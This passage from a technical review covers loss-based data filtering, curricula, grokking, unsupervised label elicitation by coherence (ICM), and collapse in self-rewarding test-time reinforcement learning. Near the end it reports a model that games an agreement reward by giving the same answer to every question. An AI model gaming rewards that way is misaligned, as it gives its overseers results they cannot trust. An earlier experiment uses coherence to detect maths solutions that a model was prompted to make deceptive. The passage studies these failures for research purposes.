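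These filters are based on different assumptions about why a model predicts some data poorly. The small-loss rule treats poor fit as a sign of error. Keeping a middle band treats moderate misfit as novelty and extreme misfit as error. Reducible-loss selection treats a poorly predicted example as novel if a model trained on held-out data predicts it well, and otherwise rejects it, whether it is wrong or merely rare. In tests where a few classes supplied most of the data, this method chose somewhat fewer examples from the rare classes than random selection did. Mindermann and colleagues warn that it could neglect minority groups, and suggest training the held-out model on data that represents every group fairly.

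Systematic bias is harder to deal with, because the held-out data corrects for an error only if it doesn't contain the same error. If a shop labels all its cardigans as jackets, and its pictures appear in both the training and the held-out data, the held-out model will learn the mistake. A mislabelled cardigan could then have losses of 5.0 and 1.0, like the new example in the table, and the rule would prioritize it for training.

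### Judging once or judging again

An example's value changes as the model learns. Once the current model's loss on the new example has fallen to 1.0, the reducible loss is zero, but it rises again if the model later forgets the example. Mindermann and colleagues recalculate the current loss for every batch, and an example they skip can still be selected in the next epoch. A perplexity filter normally scores each document once, before training, with a model that may be much weaker than the one trained on the data. SynthCoder builds a separate corpus for each family of models, since the same example can be easy for one and hard for another, but does not report rescoring it as training proceeds.

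A curriculum postpones difficult data instead of discarding it. *Preference Curriculum* (2025) starts with mostly low-perplexity text and moves harder text to later stages, where the model's loss kept falling steadily. The question is whether the order of the data helps or only its selection.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this with three curricula in which the model performed best before it reached the hardest text. The researchers trained another model on the data used up to that point, but in random order. It did better than a model trained on a random mixture of all the data, so leaving out the hardest text had helped. Training on the same data in its original order worked better still. However, the researchers chose these curricula because performance declined at the end, which made them a favourable case for leaving text out.

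Other results suggest that order matters most when resources are limited. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered text by its estimated effect on the model, and beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points with one type of model and 4.62 with another. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same phases of learning. The curricula made training more stable in small models, but the difference was smaller in larger ones.

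### Data that pays off after the loss has stopped falling

Grokking is an extreme case of delayed benefit. A network first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples, then much later gets nearly all the new examples right. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that researchers first documented this in 2022 on tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number.

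Loss-based filters would misjudge such data. Suppose a network is learning to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Before it has found the rule, it can only guess among 97 answers to a sum it has not seen, so its loss is ln 97, or about 4.57. If the held-out model has not found the rule either, its loss is also at least about 4.57, so a correct sum looks like the mislabelled example. After the network has memorised the sum, its current loss is near zero, and the sum looks already learned. Reducible loss never marks the sum as worth learning, even though continued training on such sums eventually produces the rule. A reward for compression progress could fail in the same way if it measured progress only by the loss on stored data.

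Grokking does not happen every time. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats it as a race between memorising and generalising, and finds that the range of model sizes that consistently show delayed generalisation narrows as the divisor in the arithmetic task grows. For the divisors 193, 197 and 199, no tested size showed this delay in all ten runs.

Language models do not seem to grok all at once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a model memorises different parts of its data at different times. But within matched groups of training data and test questions, such as mathematics problems, test scores jumped only after the training loss had levelled off. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) cautions that some work tested models after extra fine-tuning, which leaves it unclear whether pre-training alone caused this delay. It looks for the delay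 in grammar instead, using pairs of sentences that are each designed to test a single rule.

If the delays are real, an engineer would sometimes remove a group of data just before it became useful if she removed each group as soon as its loss stopped falling. To notice this, she would have to track performance on new questions as well as the training loss.

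## Language models that label their own data by coherence

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A language model receives unlabeled examples, chooses the labels that make the whole collection most coherent, and then trains on those labels. A data filter, by contrast, chooses among examples that already have labels. Wen and colleagues designed ICM for tasks that people cannot judge reliably, where human labels would teach a model human mistakes.

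ICM starts from a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. Wen and colleagues assume that such a model already has concepts like mathematical correctness and helpfulness, so that further training only needs to bring them out.

### Labels that predict one another

Each task is a true-or-false judgement, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. If D is the set of labelled examples, and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, the score of the labelling is

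score(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Wen and colleagues calculate each term of the sum by putting the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and reading off the probability the model gives to the remaining label. They call the sum mutual predictability. It is high when a single concept that the model knows accounts for all the labels. The weight α is normally 50.

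The first part of the score measures coherence and the second measures consistency. Without the second part, a model could score well by labelling every example "true", since each label would then be easy to predict from the others. Wen and colleagues therefore supply simple rules, for example that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right. When they removed the rule for comparing pairs of chatbot responses, the search almost always gave every pair the same label. On questions about common misconceptions, the search rarely did this even without a rule.

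A thousand examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the model cannot check them all. It searches as follows.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw an example, which may or may not have a label already.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
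5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).

T is a temperature that falls during the search, and has nothing to do with the temperature that controls how a model chooses tokens. At step n it is

T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 × ln n)

Step 4 lets the search change a wrong label before comparing scores, so a correct label that contradicts it is not automatically rejected.

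### Accepting a worse score to reach a better one

Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. It can help the learner with two theories from the section on ECHO, who was stuck because no single change raised the score. Keeping the old theory T scored 9.5, while adopting the new theory T′ together with the awkward observation e4 scored 10. An annealed search can accept T′, which leaves the score at 9.5, then accept e4, which lowers it to 9, and then reject T, which raises it to 10. The probability of accepting e4 despite the lower score is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, at a temperature of 1, and below 1 per cent at a temperature of 0.1.

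The same thing can happen in ICM. Suppose the model has labelled ten solutions without contradictions and still has to label two more, A and B. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Labelled solutions | Probability of each label, given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The first ten | 0.80 | −111.6 |
| Ten and A | 0.83 for the ten, 0.60 for A | −118.7 |
| Ten and B | 0.81 | −115.9 |
| Ten, A and B | 0.85 | −97.5 |

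A log probability is never above zero, so a new label raises the score only if it makes the other labels sufficiently easier to predict. Adding A alone lowers the score by 7.1 and adding B alone lowers it by 4.3, but adding both raises it by 14.1. A search that considered one label at a time and accepted only improvements would never add either.

At the third step, the temperature is 4.8, so ICM accepts A with probability exp(−7.1/4.8), or 23 per cent. If it then draws B, the score rises by 21, so it accepts B with certainty. By the thousandth step, the chance of accepting A would have fallen to 0.4 per cent. A rejected example returns to the pool, and the search may draw it again when other labels have changed. Lowering the weight α to 20 would raise the chance of accepting A at the third step to 55 per cent. Wen and colleagues lower α to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

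This tolerance has a limit that ordinary annealing does not. In step 3, the model always proposes its most probable label. Once the labelling is complete and consistent, and each label is the most probable given the rest, drawing an example again changes nothing at any temperature. The search can therefore recover from a temporary decline while it is adding labels, but it cannot leave such a labelling. Wen and colleagues tested how easily a bad start leads to this outcome by making all the initial labels wrong. On the questions about misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search corrected many of the wrong labels.

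### Comparison with human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3 models. The model had to identify correct solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy after training on labels from each source.

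| Task | ICM's labels | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark) | 75.1% |
| Misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark) | 81.9% |
| Chatbot responses | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (benchmark) | 77.0% |

The gender task represents problems that models solve better than people. Five human annotators were correct about 60 per cent of the time, so training on their labels could not have brought the model to 80 per cent.

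Contrast-Consistent Search, an older unsupervised method, searches for a direction in a model's internal activity that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It uses consistency but not mutual predictability, and reached only 67, 63 and 53 per cent on the first three tasks. Most of ICM's success therefore seems to come from coherence.

Wen and colleagues at first thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the search with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and another model. They could not check whether Llama's pretraining data included the benchmarks, but without examples Llama scored only slightly above chance on them.

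Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. On average, the chatbot matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another in-house reward model gave these scores, so they are not direct evidence of what users would prefer. When the Sonnet reward models were themselves tested, the one trained on ICM's 5,000 labels beat one trained on 512 human labels but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

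ICM's labels are also more useful than their accuracy suggests. Wen and colleagues found that models learned less from equally accurate labels with random errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) similarly found that coherent examples taught a model a group's values much better than incoherent examples of the same accuracy. An error that follows from a concept the model already has harms its learning less than a random error does. It is probably also harder for the model to detect, since the other labels support it.

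### When the model finds a different concept

ICM can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked a model to choose the better poem from pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem is unrelated to the sun.

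Results on moral questions are more encouraging. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that ICM cut errors reflecting social bias by more than half compared with chatbots. But Mahbub and colleagues found that human feedback helped with groups rare in pretraining data, especially on questions where the model was least certain of the group's values.

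The failure in the sun example is harmless because the result is plainly useless. But a model could also find a coherent labelling based on the wrong concept. Suppose it must label 100 political statements as true or false. If it labels them by truth, it can predict each label from the others with probability 0.75, but if it labels them by political leaning, the probability is 0.95. Mutual predictability is −28.8 for labelling by truth and −5.1 for labelling by political leaning, so the search should prefer political leaning.

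Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found this kind of failure in practice. Instead of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples with its own earlier labels in the prompt. The two methods were about equally accurate in an earlier comparison. They also tested several methods based on a model's internal activity.

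One dataset contains fact-checked political comments whose truth is unrelated to their political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which comments were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched leaning better than truth. In another test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions. This agreement was unrelated to which solution was right, but it lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

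Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures may go unnoticed, since people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM as one problem

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that ICM and two other ways of improving a model without labels solve nearly the same problem. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as

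coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

If the model's probabilities obey the axioms, the order of the questions does not affect the sum, which is the logarithm of the joint probability of the answers. Language models obey the axioms only approximately.

In their example, 30 per cent of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 per cent have mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5 per cent of all people choosing each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, while mustard with ketchup has −2.51. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, although mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries, each by 35 per cent to 30.

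This definition differs from coherence as mutual support, because a list of unrelated but nearly certain answers would also score well. It also differs from accuracy, which Qiu and colleagues measure as the share of questions answered correctly. Even with perfect probabilities, the most coherent set of answers need not be the most accurate. For a random person's sauces, guessing the mayonnaise pair gets 30 per cent of the answers right on average, and guessing mustard with ketchup gets 35 per cent.

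Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling to find coherent answers. The model starts with some answer to every question. Then, many times over, it picks a question at random and draws a new answer using the probabilities it assigns given all the other current answers. Unlike ICM, it sometimes draws a less probable answer, so it can move away from a set of answers that support one another. In the long run, it visits each set of answers with a frequency proportional to 2^(β × coherence). A higher β makes it concentrate on the most coherent sets, but can also make it very slow to move from one coherent set to another.

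The three methods relate to this procedure in different ways.

- In debate, one copy of a model argues for a claim and another argues against it, each revising its argument in reply to the other. If they take turns, this is Gibbs sampling with two questions.
- In bootstrapping, a model answers questions in sequence with its earlier answers in the prompt. It never revises an answer, so it only approximates Gibbs sampling, and only when β is close to 1.
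- ICM predicts each answer from all the others, where Qiu and colleagues' measure uses only the earlier ones.

Qiu and colleagues' proof may not apply to debate as they describe it, with both sides revising at the same time, although they say it does. Suppose the current answers are mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup on fries. If both change at once, the burger sauce changes in response to the ketchup and becomes mustard or something else, while the fries sauce changes in response to the mayonnaise and becomes mayonnaise. The answers still do not match, and they never will. If they change in turn, they match after one step.

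An important difference between ICM's measure and Qiu and colleagues' is that ICM's can give a rare set of answers a high score merely because they predict each other well. Suppose only 1 per cent of people had mayonnaise on both foods, and nobody had it on just one. Each answer would then predict the other perfectly, so ICM's mutual predictability would be 0, the highest possible value. Qiu and colleagues' measure would give the pair −6.6, lower than the −2.0 it would give each of the four common combinations.

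### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A set of answers with coherence −100 takes about 100 bits to store with the model's help, so maximising coherence means minimising description length. Qiu and colleagues use this to limit how far a set of answers can appear accurate by chance. If someone knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, and L is the description length of the whole set in bits, then with probability 1 − δ

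|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N questions| ≤ √[(2L + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 known answers and δ at 0.05, the two accuracies differ by at most 11 percentage points if the set takes 10 bits, and at most 32 if it takes 100. At 1,000 bits the limit reaches 100 points, which any two accuracies would satisfy.

The description length depends on the model used to compute it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best choice is the model with the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates correct answers. In practice they take this to be a pretrained model, and they call coherence optimal in this sense.

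The result concerns only a lower bound on accuracy, which coherence maximises only for outcomes so unlucky that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If describing the answers takes 100 bits, log₂(1/δ) might have to be 1,000. The bound is then the expected accuracy minus √(2,000/N), which guarantees almost nothing until N is close to 2,000. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best worst-case bound can still perform worse than others on typical problems, and that they have not compared coherence with other forms of regularization.

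The theorem also assumes that some answers are known, but ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining data takes the place of these answers, because the model's probabilities already reflect it. They give an informal argument for this but no proof.

### Early experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence can expose deception. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related maths problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions scored higher when Qiu and colleagues subtracted these separate log probabilities from the log probability of the whole group. This difference is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure, so the experiment tests mutual support, not the theorem's definition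 of coherence. All the deceptive solutions came from a model prompted to deceive, and one trained to deceive might be harder to catch.

In a second experiment, a model with a billion parameters revised its answers to 100 school maths problems over 40 rounds. Averaged over 100 runs, its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent on these problems and from about 30 to 40 per cent on separate test questions. Accuracy on the original problems peaked at 46 per cent in the average run, near round 20, but about half of that gain was later lost. Part of the peak is luck, because it is the best of many rounds in each run, and picking that round would have required knowing the answers. In preliminary runs, the model sometimes began to give only a narrow range of answers. To reduce this, Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers using the original prompt instead of the revised one.

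A third experiment shows how a set of answers can become more coherent without becoming more correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the clearest of three set-ups and that the other two were less consistent.

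### Can a coherent falsehood win?

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on a conspiracy theory. They reply that the search starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of factual text, so most false systems conflict with something it has learned and get a low probability. This is a fair answer to the isolation objection in its general form, because the pretraining data connects the model to the world in a way that coherence alone cannot.

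The reply is weaker when the pretraining data is biased. Suppose a model has to answer twenty related questions, and it gives a probability of 0.6 to a popular misconception that implies a wrong answer to every one and 0.4 to the correct theory. The false answers take 0.74 bits to describe and the true ones take 1.32, so the most coherent set is wrong on every question. Asking more questions on the same subject would not help if the misconception implied wrong answers to those too. The true set would be the most coherent if the wrong answers were unrelated to each other, but coherence favors whichever system of answers is most probable in the model, whether or not it is true.

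Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in this way. They require the truth to have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the model. In the example, the truth fails this test, as it should, because its description is longer than the average of 0.97 bits. But the condition is too weak, because the truth must also have a shorter description than its strongest rival. Suppose the correct theory has a probability of 0.3, the misconception has 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over a thousand muddled sets of answers. The truth takes 1.74 bits, well below the average of 4.6, but the method still chooses the misconception because its description is shorter.

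They also argue that false ideologies have usually failed when they clashed with new observations, but neither ICM nor Gibbs sampling collects any. Both revise the answers to a fixed list of questions, using only the evidence in the model's weights. The political comments in Canavan and colleagues' tests suggest that misleading concepts can determine the labels even when those weights contain a good deal of factual information.

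### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simpler method that compares a model's answers to the same question. The model answers each question many times and receives a reward for every answer that matches the most common one. It doesn't need to be given the correct answers, so it can train on the same questions it has to solve.

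Suppose a model's most common answer is correct on 70 of 100 questions, and it gives that answer 60 per cent of the time. On the other 30, it gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and one wrong answer more often. Its accuracy starts at 51 per cent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent, but it gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

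*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own samples drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a wrong majority answer and gives correct answers nothing, which makes the wrong majority larger in the next round. Wrong majorities also become much more common as questions get harder. Agreement is weak evidence in such cases because samples from one model share the same errors, like repeated readings from one faulty instrument.

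In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on agreement and rewards based on confidence, such as low uncertainty about each token. Performance rose at first and later fell under every method. They explain that all these rewards sharpen the preferences the model started with, which helps only if the model tends to be correct when it is confident. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on engineering choices.

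Sharpening alone would leave accuracy at 70 per cent in the example, so a later fall must have another cause. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites work by Shafayat and colleagues in which the model learned to exploit the reward. The model uses the same weights for every question, and if it answered "0" to everything, it would agree with itself perfectly. ICM could fail in the same way by giving every example the same label, but it has rules about contradictions that help prevent this, while a reward for agreement on one question at a time has no such rules.

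### Attempts to prevent the collapse

An obvious remedy is to keep the model's answers varied, for example by adding a fixed bonus for rare answers. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the reward for each answer by the spread of rewards in its group. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that the bonus prevented collapse when added before this division but not when added after it. This is probably because the spread shrinks as answers converge, so the division magnifies the reward for agreement but not a bonus added afterward.

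However, variety cannot correct a wrong majority. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and the model gives a wrong one 60 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent. Mixing its answers equally with random guesses changes these figures to 35 and 20 per cent. The right answer stays in the sample but still loses the vote. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* proves that any exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order from most to least likely.

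Chance also affects which answer wins. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training as a race between the leading answers, whose outcome is random because the reward depends on the samples drawn. If a model gives the right answer 55 per cent of the time and a single wrong one otherwise, the wrong answer will win 38 per cent of majority votes over nine samples. Early wins for the wrong answer can then make later ones more likely. The TTRL-Guard safeguard is meant to intervene when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes, but according to the survey, its reward still depends on the model's own answers.

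Training on less data is safer. He and colleagues found that models trained on small, specialised sets of questions did not collapse, even when all their initial majority answers were wrong. Wrong votes could even improve a model's reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a possible explanation by considering a whole batch of questions together. Errors in the reward largely cancel out if they push the weights in unrelated directions, but any component they share accumulates as a systematic bias.

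Other methods use evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool, which can overturn a false majority. He and colleagues had the model verify its answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving, and it kept improving without the usual collapse. They consider this evidence preliminary, and the approach requires a check that is more reliable than the model's first answer.
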